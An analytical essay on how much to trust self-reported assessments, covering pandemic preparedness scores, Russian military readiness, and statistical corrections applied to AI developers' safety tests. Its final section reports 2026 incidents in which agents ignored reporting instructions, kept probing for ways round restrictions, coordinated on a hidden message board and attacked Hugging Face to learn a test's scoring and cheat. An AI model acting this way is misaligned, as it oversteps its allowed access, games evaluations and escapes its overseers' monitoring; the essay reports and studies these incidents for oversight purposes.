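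The date of the comparison also affects the answer. In *The Global Health Security Index* (2022), Goldschmidt followed the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom through two years of the pandemic. (He counts 20 countries but names 19.)

| Date | Correlation between index score and COVID-19 deaths per head |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
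| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

In July 2020, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had four of the five lowest death rates in the group. A year later, they had four of the five highest. Goldschmidt compares such countries to castles that seem well defended because nobody has seriously attacked them yet. An analyst who stopped in July 2020 might have concluded that preparation was useless or even harmful, because some of the countries had not yet faced a serious outbreak.

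The later figures, too, only partly support the index. Goldschmidt also looked at excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. By July 2021 their correlation was −0.69 with the index and −0.71 with national income per head, so income predicted excess deaths about as well as the index did.

### Correcting the count of deaths

Countries with good health systems may also look worse because they count more of their dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided each country's reported COVID-19 deaths by an estimate of the true total. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 75 per cent of their estimated deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. At those rates, 100 reported deaths correspond to about 134 estimated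 deaths in high-income countries and more than 1,100 in sub-Saharan Africa.

The researchers then compared preparedness scores again with reported deaths, with the estimated totals, and with totals that also allowed for the age of the population. The table gives the results for the first 300 days of each country's epidemic, adjusted for national income. Each figure is the factor by which the death rate differed when a country's score was 10 per cent higher, so 0.90 means a death rate 10 per cent lower.

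| Deaths used | Global Health Security Index | Joint External Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Estimated total deaths | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The corrections reversed the direction of the relation, as in the invented example of A and B. In the first two rows, the margins of error are wide enough that there may be no relation. In the last row, the result is clear for the Joint External Evaluation and borderline for the index.

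This correction calls for caution. Its exact size depends on a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which was used to estimate the true totals because nobody counted the missing deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues tried other estimates of excess deaths, from WHO and *The Economist*, they no longer found that countries with higher index scores had counted more completely. They also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after the pandemic had begun and so could reflect some of what countries did in it. One of them works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. None of this makes the correction wrong, and some correction is plainly necessary.

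*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) needed less modelling because it covered only the 59 countries with complete monthly records of deaths from all causes. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths, but when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relation was no longer significant in most years. Both groups were small, so a modest benefit from preparation would be hard to detect. Complete records are also most common in richer countries, so the study leaves out many of the places where preparation might have made the most difference. Still, together with Goldschmidt's income figures, it suggests that much of what the index measures is how rich and well run a country is.

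American states differ less than countries do in wealth and in how they count deaths, but the results there were mixed too. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) divided March to December 2020 into three periods. In the first, states with higher scores on either of two preparedness indices reported more deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one of the indices had fewer excess deaths.

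### Familiar diseases and a new one

The Joint External Evaluation is a better guide to deaths from diseases that health services already know than to deaths from COVID-19. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, studied 91 countries and allowed for age, wealth, access to health care and other differences. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. These countries had more reported COVID-19 deaths three months into the pandemic, but the difference was not significant after six or twelve months. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, found that the overall score had no significant relation to COVID-19 deaths per million in 96 countries, but higher scores went with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia.

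Jain and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The evaluators check whether a country has laboratories and procedures, but pay much less attention to how fast it could expand them. In April 2020, the United States was approaching 4 million COVID-19 tests, while Nigeria, with well over half as many people, had done fewer than 7,000. A laboratory that handles a cholera outbreak well may be far too small for a pandemic. One of Betts's questions is "ready for what?", and a high score may be fair evidence that a country is ready for known diseases, but not that it is ready for a new one.

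In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (2023), Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer defend the scores on different grounds. They argue that the assessors meant the scores to find gaps in a country's defences, and that filling those gaps is necessary for a good response but does not guarantee one. For example, a country can have excellent laboratories but leaders who ignore them. Stoto and colleagues think differences in leadership and public trust are a major reason the scores failed to predict deaths.

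This is a reasonable defence of the assessors, but it limits how others can use their work. If a high score does little to predict how a country will respond, readers should treat it as an inventory of capacities. The claim that these capacities are necessary also needs its own evidence, such as a case in which a country fared worse because it lacked one.

### Countries' scores for themselves

Researchers have also compared countries' pandemic outcomes with the annual scores countries give themselves, which are usually more generous than outside evaluators' scores. Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from COVID-19*, reviewed nine studies and found that higher scores generally went with fewer cases and deaths, but with serious exceptions. Wong and others (2021) found fewer cases in higher-scoring countries during the 30 days after the first case, but Kachali and others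 (2022) found higher death rates in better-ranked countries during the 60 days after the first death. Both periods are short and early, so these results raise the same doubts about timing and counting as the first studies of the outside scores.

Satria and Tsai (2025), in *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, studied 80 countries in a later year, 2021. Countries that scored themselves higher also did better on a measure of epidemic severity, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for civil liberties and government effectiveness. A link between self-assessment scores and quality of life remained, which Satria and Tsai see as a sign of resilience. But their measure of quality of life combines happiness, peace, economic growth and human development, so the result may show only that countries where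 life is good also score themselves highly, and it provides very little evidence about whether they can control an outbreak.

Self-assessments may be more informative about ordinary outbreaks. Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul (2020), in *Are countries' self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?*, compared scores from 2016 and 2017 with outbreak reports from WHO and from ProMED-mail, a disease-alert service. According to Satria and Tsai, countries with low scores had a significantly greater risk of poor results. This matches the pattern for the Joint External Evaluation. ProMED-mail also has the advantage of not depending on what governments choose to announce.

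Satria, Tsai and Turbat (2022), in *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*, found that 98 of 154 countries raised their average score between 2019 and 2020. They had expected a disaster to make countries rate themselves more modestly. Some of the increase may be real, since governments spent heavily on emergency plans and border checks. Of the 56 countries whose scores did not rise, 26 were rich, and Satria and colleagues suggest that some of these had begun to mark themselves more strictly, in which case a falling score could be a sign of greater honesty. A reader cannot tell from the two scores alone whether a country's capacity or its marking has changed.

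### Russia's army before February 2022

Outside analysts can also be badly wrong about an organisation that hides its weaknesses. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western specialists expected Russia to win quickly. Its forces failed to take Kyiv and had withdrawn from northern Ukraine by early April.

*The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviews what the specialists had written. Cohen and O'Brien argue that the specialists gave too much weight to Russia's modern weapons, military reforms and doctrine, and paid too little attention to Ukraine. Outsiders could count many of the weapons and read about the reforms and doctrine, but it was far harder to find out from abroad how well crews had trained, whether anyone had maintained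 the vehicles, or whether officers told their superiors about problems.

Russia's own leaders may not have known either. In the essay *Readiness Displayed*, Childers (2022), a US Army officer who worked on readiness reports, says that the Russian system relied on inspections and large, scripted manoeuvres instead of asking commanders what was wrong with their units. He thinks some commanders must have known about the problems, but that corruption and pressure to show success kept this information from reaching the top. That is plausible, although he offers no Russian documents to support it. He also contrasts Russia's methods with the honest reports he expects from American commanders, but GAO's findings about those commanders give reason to doubt the contrast.

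Some of his evidence also fails the checks on a record. He cites social media pictures of abandoned vehicles and of an air-defence system with ruined tyres. People are more likely to photograph a tank being towed by a tractor than one driving past, so the pictures show that breakdowns happened but not how common they were. To calculate the breakdown rate, an analyst would need to know how many vehicles took part and how far they drove.

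Analysts also disagree about what the first weeks of the war tested. In *What Russia Got Wrong* (2023), published before Cohen and O'Brien's study, Dara Massicot, a specialist on the Russian military, put much of the blame on the invasion plan. The plan assumed that Ukraine would hardly resist, departed from Russia's own military principles and was kept secret from many of the troops who had to carry it out. If she is right, the specialists could have been roughly right about the army's strength and still wrong to forecast a quick victory. The two explanations overlap, because an army whose leaders believe false reports is likely to make bad plans. But they imply different corrections. If the specialists misjudged the troops, they needed better evidence about training and maintenance, but if the plan was the main problem, they also needed to ask how Russia's leaders would use the army, which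 they could not have learned by inspecting its equipment.

The forecast of a quick Russian victory depended on the strength of both armies, so a mistake about Ukraine alone could make it wrong. It also covered only one task, a rapid attack on a large country. In 2023, Russian troops behind minefields and trenches stopped a Ukrainian offensive in the south. Anyone who had judged the whole Russian army by its failure at Kyiv would have underrated its ability to defend.

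## Working out how much to discount a report

When an organisation tends to overrate itself, the simplest correction is to find out how much similar reports have overstated performance and subtract that amount. Public health has unusually good data for this, because many countries have scored themselves in the same year that outside evaluators scored them.

### Subtracting a measured gap

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 such pairs of assessments from 93 countries. Matching the indicators that covered the same capacity gave 1,445 pairs of scores, which were converted from five levels to a scale running from 20 points for level 1 to 100 for level 5. On average, countries scored themselves 13.2 points higher than the evaluators did (95 per cent interval 10.3 to 16.0), or about two thirds of a level.

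The gap was much larger in the early years than in the later ones, so the correction depends heavily on which period is used.

| Period | Pairs of assessments | Average gap in points | Corrected value of a self-score of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 52 | 20 | 50 |
| 2018–20 | 31 | 8 | 62 |
| 2021 to mid-2022 | 3 | Too few to use | – |
| Mid-2022 to 2023 | 22 | 6 | 64 |
| All years | 108 | 13.2 | 57 |

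A corrected score of 50 puts the country halfway between levels 2 and 3, while 64 puts it a little above level 3. An analyst should use the gap from the period when countries filled in the same version of the form as the report being checked. The gap for all years is a poor choice for any particular report, because nearly half of the pairs used to calculate it come from the first period.

Corrections by region have the same weakness. The gap was 22.9 points in WHO's South-East Asia region and 8.0 in its European region. Seven of the ten South-East Asian evaluations took place in 2016–17, when the worldwide gap averaged 20 points, so the region's figure partly reflects the date rather than officials' candour. In Europe, contrary to the worldwide trend, agreement worsened in the latest editions, so the region's average over all years may understate the present gap.

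Subtracting a fixed number of points also fails near the ends of the scale. Taking 20 points from a self-score of 30 gives 10, but the lowest possible score is 20, so the true gap must be smaller for countries that give themselves very low scores.

### An average gap and a single country

The interval of 10.3 to 16.0 reflects the uncertainty in the average gap, and individual countries' gaps vary much more widely than that. If the 108 assessments were independent, an interval that wide implies that their gaps had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 15 points. About 95 per cent of countries would then have a gap between −16 and 43 points, where a negative gap means that the evaluators gave the higher score. If a country gave itself 70, the evaluators' score could be anywhere from 27 to 86.

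This calculation is rough, and some of the spread arises because the gap shrank over the years, so the range for a recent report may be narrower. Even so, a correction of 6 or 13 points is small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

A Bland-Altman plot shows this spread and whether the gap between the two scores depends on their level. Each country is a point, placed horizontally by the average of its two scores and vertically by the difference between them. One line marks the average difference, and two more mark the limits of agreement, usually 1.96 standard deviations above and below it.

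In WHO's data, Bishowkarma and colleagues found that countries agreed least with their evaluators when their scores averaged between 40 and 80, where a country with a self-score of 70 will usually fall. They take the closer agreement below 40 as confirmation that those countries lack the capacities. That is probably right, but two scores near either end of the scale have less room to differ, so close agreement there is weak evidence of honest reporting.

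A correlation cannot replace the plot, because it doesn't show how far self-scores exceed true scores. If every country added exactly 15 points to its true score, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly. In a study of International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores and health coverage, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.92 between self-scores and evaluators' scores in 96 countries, although the evaluators' scores were lower.

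On staffing, by contrast, the average self-score in that study was 55.9 and the evaluators' average was equivalent to 56.0, so there was almost no gap to subtract. But staffing also had the lowest correlation of any area, at 0.51, which means that many countries' two scores differed considerably and the differences cancelled out. Some countries may have changed between the two scores, since the self-scores all date from 2019 and the evaluations from 2016 to 2019. Subtracting the average gap works best when the gap is clear and the correlation is high. It would not help at all with a correlation near zero, as in the Army's training data.

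### Why a gap can close

The fall from 20 points to 6 may partly reflect more honest reporting by health ministries, but the forms also changed. The questionnaire that countries first used lacked the five levels, so its scores were less comparable with the evaluators'. Bishowkarma and colleagues think an incremental scoring scheme in the latest editions probably helped bring the scores together.

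Even the improved self-assessment form of 2018 set some easier standards than the evaluators' tool. In *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021) matched 23 of the form's 24 indicators to that tool, but ten of the 23 tended to require less detail. One indicator on emergency communications corresponded to five in the evaluators' tool. A ministry could therefore report honestly that it had reached a level and still receive a lower score from the evaluators. That part of the gap came from differing definitions, and clearer wording could remove it.

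Self-assessors and external evaluators may also influence each other. According to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*, officials in Sierra Leone hold a yearly workshop where they complete the compulsory self-assessment and also score the country on the evaluators' tool. With practice, they may learn to score as an evaluator would. The country's officials may also influence the evaluators, because an external evaluation starts from the country's own account, which the evaluators then check.

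The study also didn't follow the same countries throughout. Only 15 of the 108 evaluations were repeat visits, so the fall in the gap is mostly a difference between countries that volunteered early and those that volunteered late. In the latest period, 25 of the 28 indicators showed no significant difference, but with only 22 evaluations the study could easily have missed a modest one. The self-scores were still 6 points higher overall.

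The evaluators' score may also be wrong. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, acknowledge that there is no gold standard for measuring this kind of capacity and that an evaluation depends on who is in the visiting team. A corrected score of 64 is therefore an estimate of the score evaluators would have given. It does not measure how the country would cope with an epidemic, and evaluators' scores were a poor guide to deaths from COVID-19.

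To correct an AI developer's scores in the same way, an analyst would need many cases in which the developer and an outsider measured the same thing on the same model. The figure from health ministries can't replace those cases.

### Reports that say only yes or no

A commander may report that a battalion is ready, or a developer that a model is safe to release, without giving any score from which to subtract. For these reports, the analyst needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the report:

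odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1.

Suppose that 95 per cent of ready units say they are ready, but so do 80 per cent of unready ones. The likelihood ratio of a "ready" report is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. If the analyst began with even odds, the report raises them to 1.19 to 1, and the probability of readiness goes from 50 to 54 per cent. A "not ready" report has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, and would lower the probability from 50 to 20 per cent.

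| Probability of readiness before the report | After "ready" | After "not ready" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 6% |
| 50% | 54% | 20% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% |

The good report barely changes the analyst's mind in any row. The arithmetic would be the same if the commanders of four out of five unready units honestly reported "ready" because they had never seen their units under pressure.

The hard part is finding the two percentages, because an audit often supplies only one. In the Bradley case, 96 of the 117 vehicles that inspectors found unfit, or 82 per cent, had received a good report. The audit cannot show how often the brigade gave a good report to a fit vehicle, because the inspectors found no fit vehicles.

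One percentage can still set an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Even if every fit vehicle received a good report, the ratio could be no higher than 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.22. Starting from even odds, a good report from a brigade like this one would raise the probability that a vehicle was fit to 55 per cent at most. However, one brigade is a small basis for judging others, and its commander was using a looser standard than the inspectors.

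Analysts can also go wrong by counting the same report several times. Twelve monthly reports of "ready", each with a ratio of 1.19, would raise even odds to about 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 per cent, if the commander made a fresh judgement every month. If last month's grade simply carries over, as GAO heard, the twelve reports provide little more evidence than one, and the probability should stay near 54 per cent.

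### Admissions against interest

In the example, a "not ready" report divides the odds by four, while a "ready" report raises them by less than a fifth. The "not ready" report carries more weight because it is an admission against interest, a statement likely to hurt whoever makes it, and few organisations would make one if it were false. In GAO's audit, for example, the observers' comments supported the light infantry commander's five low grades but not his high one.

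The analyst has to establish which statements are actually against the speaker's interest. A unit that wants more money or spare parts has a reason to look unready. If 40 per cent of unready units and 30 per cent of ready ones said "not ready" to support a budget request, that statement would lower the probability that a unit is ready only from 50 to 43 per cent.

AI developers can have mixed motives of this kind. A statement that a new model is dangerously capable may worry regulators, but it also advertises the model's power to customers and investors. An announcement that a safeguard failed, or that staff broke the company's own rules, has much less advertising value.

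An admission is evidence about the fault it describes, but it should not automatically make the rest of the report more believable, because a writer who wants to seem frank can admit a few harmless faults.

### Pooling an inside test with an outside one

Sometimes both the developer and an outside team have tested the same safeguard. Suppose a developer gets past its own filter once in 100 attempts, and an outside team gets past it four times in 50. The failure rate is 1 per cent in the developer's test and 8 per cent in the outsiders' test. If both teams had the same chance of success on each attempt, the outsiders would get at least four of the five successes only about 4 per cent of the time. The outsiders were probably better attackers or used stronger attacks.

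The analyst could ignore the developer's test or add the two together as equals. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they have data from an earlier trial, and one of their methods, the power prior, allows a compromise. It counts the earlier trials at a fraction of their number:

failure rate = (outside failures + *w* × inside failures) ÷ (outside trials + *w* × inside trials)

The weight *w* runs from 0, which ignores the developer's test, to 1, which treats its trials as equal to the outsiders'. The method is called a power prior because it raises the probability of the developer's results to the power *w*. For a particular series of *n* trials with *x* failures, that probability is *p*ˣ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ, where *p* is the failure rate. Raising it to the power *w* multiplies both exponents by *w*, as if there had been *wx* failures in *wn* trials. *A novel equivalence probability weighted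 power prior for using historical control data* gives the same result for yes-or-no data in general.

| Weight | Developer's trials count as | Total failures ÷ total trials | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 ÷ 50 | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.1 ÷ 60 | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 4.5 ÷ 100 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 5 ÷ 150 | 3.3% |

At a weight of 0.1, the developer's single failure counts as a tenth of a failure. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes such figures as "pseudo-counts", which express how strong the earlier information is. Their total is the effective sample size, here 10 trials.

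It is often more useful to discuss the effective sample size than the weight. If the developer had run 10,000 trials with the same failure rate of 1 per cent, a weight of 0.1 would still leave it with 1,000 trials against the outsiders' 50. The estimate would be 1.3 per cent, and the outside test would hardly affect it. To give the developer's results the influence of 10 trials, the analyst would need a weight of 0.001. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons to reduce the weight of earlier data: a very large old data set can overwhelm a small new one, and the two studies may have used different procedures.

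### Justifying the weight

The FDA, the American medicines regulator, published draft guidance in January 2026 on how drug companies may use earlier data in this way. The agency asks them to consider how good and how recent the data are, and how closely the earlier patients, treatments and measurements match those in the new trial. Companies should choose their sources and methods in advance, and should include evidence against the drug so that they don't borrow only from favourable studies.

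These questions also apply to a developer's test. The trials deserve more weight if the developer tested the version now on sale, used the outsiders' definition of a failure, chose the attacks before seeing any results and released the record of every attempt. They deserve less weight if the attackers were employees who had only a few hours. Two sensible analysts might still choose different weights, such as 0.1 and 0.3, but they would know what they disagreed about.

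FDA's guidance also explains why full weight can be dangerous. If a drug works in adults and the company counts the adult data in full, those data may meet the standard for success before anyone has treated a child. A trial in children would then make little difference, whatever it found. An outside test of an AI model would likewise make little difference if the developer's own results were enough to settle the question.

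Some methods use the data to set the weight given to an earlier study, lowering it when the two sets of results disagree. They offer some protection against a misleading earlier study, but they are much better at detecting conflict than at confirming agreement. *Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) applied one to a psychology experiment that other laboratories had repeated. One laboratory found the same effect as the original study, 0.21 on a standard scale, but the 95 per cent interval for the weight ran from 0.12 to 1, so almost any weight remained plausible. Another laboratory found an effect of 0.44, and the interval ran from 0 to 0.62.

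*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with the usual starting assumptions, conflicting data can push the weight given to the earlier data to 0, but matching data can never push it to 1. Larger samples don't change this, because two studies still provide only two observations, one each, on whether they measure the same thing. An analyst therefore has to justify the weight mainly from knowledge of how the tests were done.

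Because the weight is a judgement, the analyst should show the result for several weights. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* recommends repeating the analysis with different fixed weights. *RAndomized Clinical Trial Of NAfamostat Mesylate*, a study of a drug for COVID-19 pneumonia, planned to discount the earlier evidence by 0, 50 and 100 per cent. According to *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, one can argue that a trial is not yet conclusive if its result changes with the starting assumptions.

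In the filter example, it may be simplest to report the weight at which the decision changes. If a buyer will accept a failure rate of up to 5 per cent, the filter passes only when the developer's trials are given a weight of at least 0.375. The buyer can then decide whether those trials should count for at least three eighths as much as an outsider's, which is easier than choosing an exact weight.

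Unlike subtraction, giving a biased result less weight only reduces the effect of the bias. If the developer's attacks were too easy, its failure rate is too low, and any weight above 0 pulls the estimate down. When there is good evidence of how large the bias is, the FDA guidance allows for a model that corrects it directly, much as an analyst would subtract the gap between a country's scores. Without that evidence, the outside result alone may be the safest estimate, even though it comes from fewer trials.

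### What a test without failures proves

Developers often report that a test produced no failures. The estimated failure rate is then zero, but the true rate may be higher. A more useful figure is the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, the bound that applies to uneventful records.

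| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three trials without a failure are compatible with a safeguard that fails more often than it works. Fifty rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent but not one of 5 per cent, which could be far too high for a filter meant to block requests for help with weapons.

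The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester sets a model ten dangerous tasks and lets it try each one 30 times, and it never succeeds. If all 300 attempts are independent, the bound on its success rate is 1 per cent. If a model that fails a task once will always fail it, there are only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26 per cent. The correct bound will usually lie between the two.

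Published results make it hard to judge how much to discount a report. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, allowing 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula as the number of independent trials. The audit deliberately selected zero or near-zero results, so it cannot show how common they are.

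A bare "0 per cent" is even less informative. A reader needs the number of trials to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the rounding rule to be sure that there were no failures, because four failures in 1,000 trials also round to 0 per cent.

The trials must also resemble the situations that matter. Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single refusal is weak evidence even about that prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimates of the failure rate began near zero with few samples and levelled off only after a moderate number of repetitions. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, while an attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting one.

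A clean test can be good evidence for a safety claim, depending on how common harmful answers were before. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the security firm APIsec, Kaur (2026) uses likelihood ratios to work out which claims clean tests can support. Suppose an organisation claims that a new model has halved the rate of harmful answers, and a test of 520 prompts finds none. If the old rate was 1 per cent, that result is almost 14 times more likely if the claim is true than if the rate hasn't changed, and a reader who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance would raise that to 93 per cent. If the old rate was 0.1 per cent, the result is only 1.3 times more likely, and the reader would raise the chance to just 56 per cent.

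A single failure can count in the developer's favour. If the old rate was 1 per cent, the 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers at that rate, or between two and three if the rate has halved, as the developer claims. A report of just one is about seven times more probable if the claim is true. If the old rate was 0.1 per cent, one failure is evidence against the claim.

For very rare harms, larger tests soon become impractical. By Kaur's formula, a clean test needs about 460 prompts to shift the odds tenfold when the old rate is 1 per cent, but about 460,000 when it is 1 in 100,000. These figures assume independent trials that all have the same chance of producing harm, which makes the tests look more informative than they are.

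Better attackers solve this with less effort than more prompts would. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If a model survives that one campaign, the odds that it is safe rise ninefold. If the campaign would instead break 85 per cent of safe models, surviving it raises the odds only by half. These rates are invented, and finding the real ones would require trying the same methods on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Still, the example shows why an attacker's success rate on its own is a poor measure of a test's value.

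### When to discard a report

Discounting a report assumes that it contains some information. If an organisation would have written the same words whether or not they were true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst should leave the report out of the calculation. A report on a scripted manoeuvre that always ends in victory is an example. So is a report on a safety test that the developer kept changing until the model passed, unless the earlier attempts are also available.

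Invented figures also belong in this category. Subtracting 20 points from an invented figure only produces another one, which can do harm by giving the analyst a starting point that seems reasonable. A genuine result belongs here too if the product has since changed so much that nobody can say which parts still apply.

A claim may also be too vague to use. If a developer calls its safeguards "robust" but won't say against whom, an analyst can't estimate how often such a claim would be true. It is better to ask for a testable version than to guess at a discount.

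Almost every organisation has a motive to exaggerate, so that motive alone is not enough reason to discard a report. Discarding a report also doesn't mean believing the opposite. If units always report "ready" whether or not they are, the report doesn't change the probability that a unit is ready. An analyst needs some other reason to lower that probability, such as the result of an inspection.

Parts of a report may still be useful after an analyst rejects its headline figure. An organisation that inflates its successes has little reason to invent failures, so its admissions of failure may still be credible. Dates and version numbers may also be usable, because others can check them.

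### How a known discount invites inflation

A correction that works on past reports may stop working once the people who write them know about it. Suppose a donor announces that it will subtract 13 points from every country's self-score before deciding whom to trust with a grant. A country that deserves 60 and reports 60 now receives 47, and would have to claim 73 to get the score it deserves. Honest countries lose most, and their officials learn to exaggerate by 13 points.

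The donor's correction is accurate only if every country adds exactly 13 points. Some will add more, hoping to gain an advantage, and the next study will find a larger gap. If the donor then raises the discount, every country will have a reason to inflate again. The scale also stops at 100, so countries that deserve 90 and 95 will both claim 100, and no subtraction can recover the difference between them.

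The analyst can avoid part of this problem by basing each organisation's discount on how accurate its past reports proved when checked. A country whose last self-score matched the evaluators' score would face no deduction, so its officials would have something to lose by exaggerating. This requires regular checks, and it discourages exaggeration only among officials who expect to be checked again.

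This partly conflicts with FDA's advice to choose a method in advance. A drug company that borrows from an old trial usually has the results already, so announcing a weight can't change them, but a developer that has not yet written its system card can respond to the announcement. The analyst can publish beforehand what will earn a higher weight, such as complete records and skilled attackers, and then set the weight after the developer has submitted its results but before seeing the outsiders' results. The developer can then earn a higher weight only by running a better test, and the analyst cannot adjust the weight to reach a preferred answer.

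## What incidents and outside tests show about AI developers' safety claims

To work out how much to discount an AI developer's safety claims, an analyst needs cases that show both what the developer claimed and what its models did. Several became public within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Most involved agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Most also happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, for which the testers had switched off the products' usual safeguards. The incidents are therefore direct evidence of how well developers contain and monitor their own models, but only indirect evidence about the products customers use.

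### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI had relied on a standard set of tests to decide whether a model was fit to deploy. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reported that when staff began limited use of a new model that could work alone for very long periods, it behaved in ways those tests had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but it also posted them on a public website. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round, whereas earlier models had usually given up.

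OpenAI found these failures itself. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It didn't say when the failures happened, but access had resumed "several weeks" before the announcement, so the public learned of them at least several weeks after they happened.

The evidence that the repair worked is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before. It gave no counts, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. OpenAI itself rated the missed actions as low severity. One was a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing space without a good reason, which a stricter judge might have rated as more severe.

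OpenAI added that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards since access resumed. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that its agents had attacked another company. The statement may still have been true, because it concerned the internal use of one model, and the attack came from separate tests. But anyone who read it as a claim about OpenAI's control over its models in general would have been badly wrong.

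### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access and no contact with one another.

Both assumptions failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI reported that no model had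 ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it, cut off the intruders and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. OpenAI's staff found the connection to the attack on 20 July, after an alert the day before about unusual activity inside the company's systems, and OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it knew what had happened, but its monitoring had not detected the attack while it was going on.

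There had been earlier chances to stop it. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August sets out the warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
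| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, restricted access and resumed testing on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and did not act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood what the message board meant. Its handling of the 27 June warning is the hardest to excuse, because the responders knew by then which test the activity came from. Still, a hacking test produces suspicious activity by design, so the decision may have looked more reasonable at the time.

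OpenAI could have been wrong about the isolation without anyone there lying. Some employees had evidence against it, but those with the power to stop the tests either did not have it or did not understand it. An outside analyst who interviewed only senior staff in early July could have been given an honest but false assurance.

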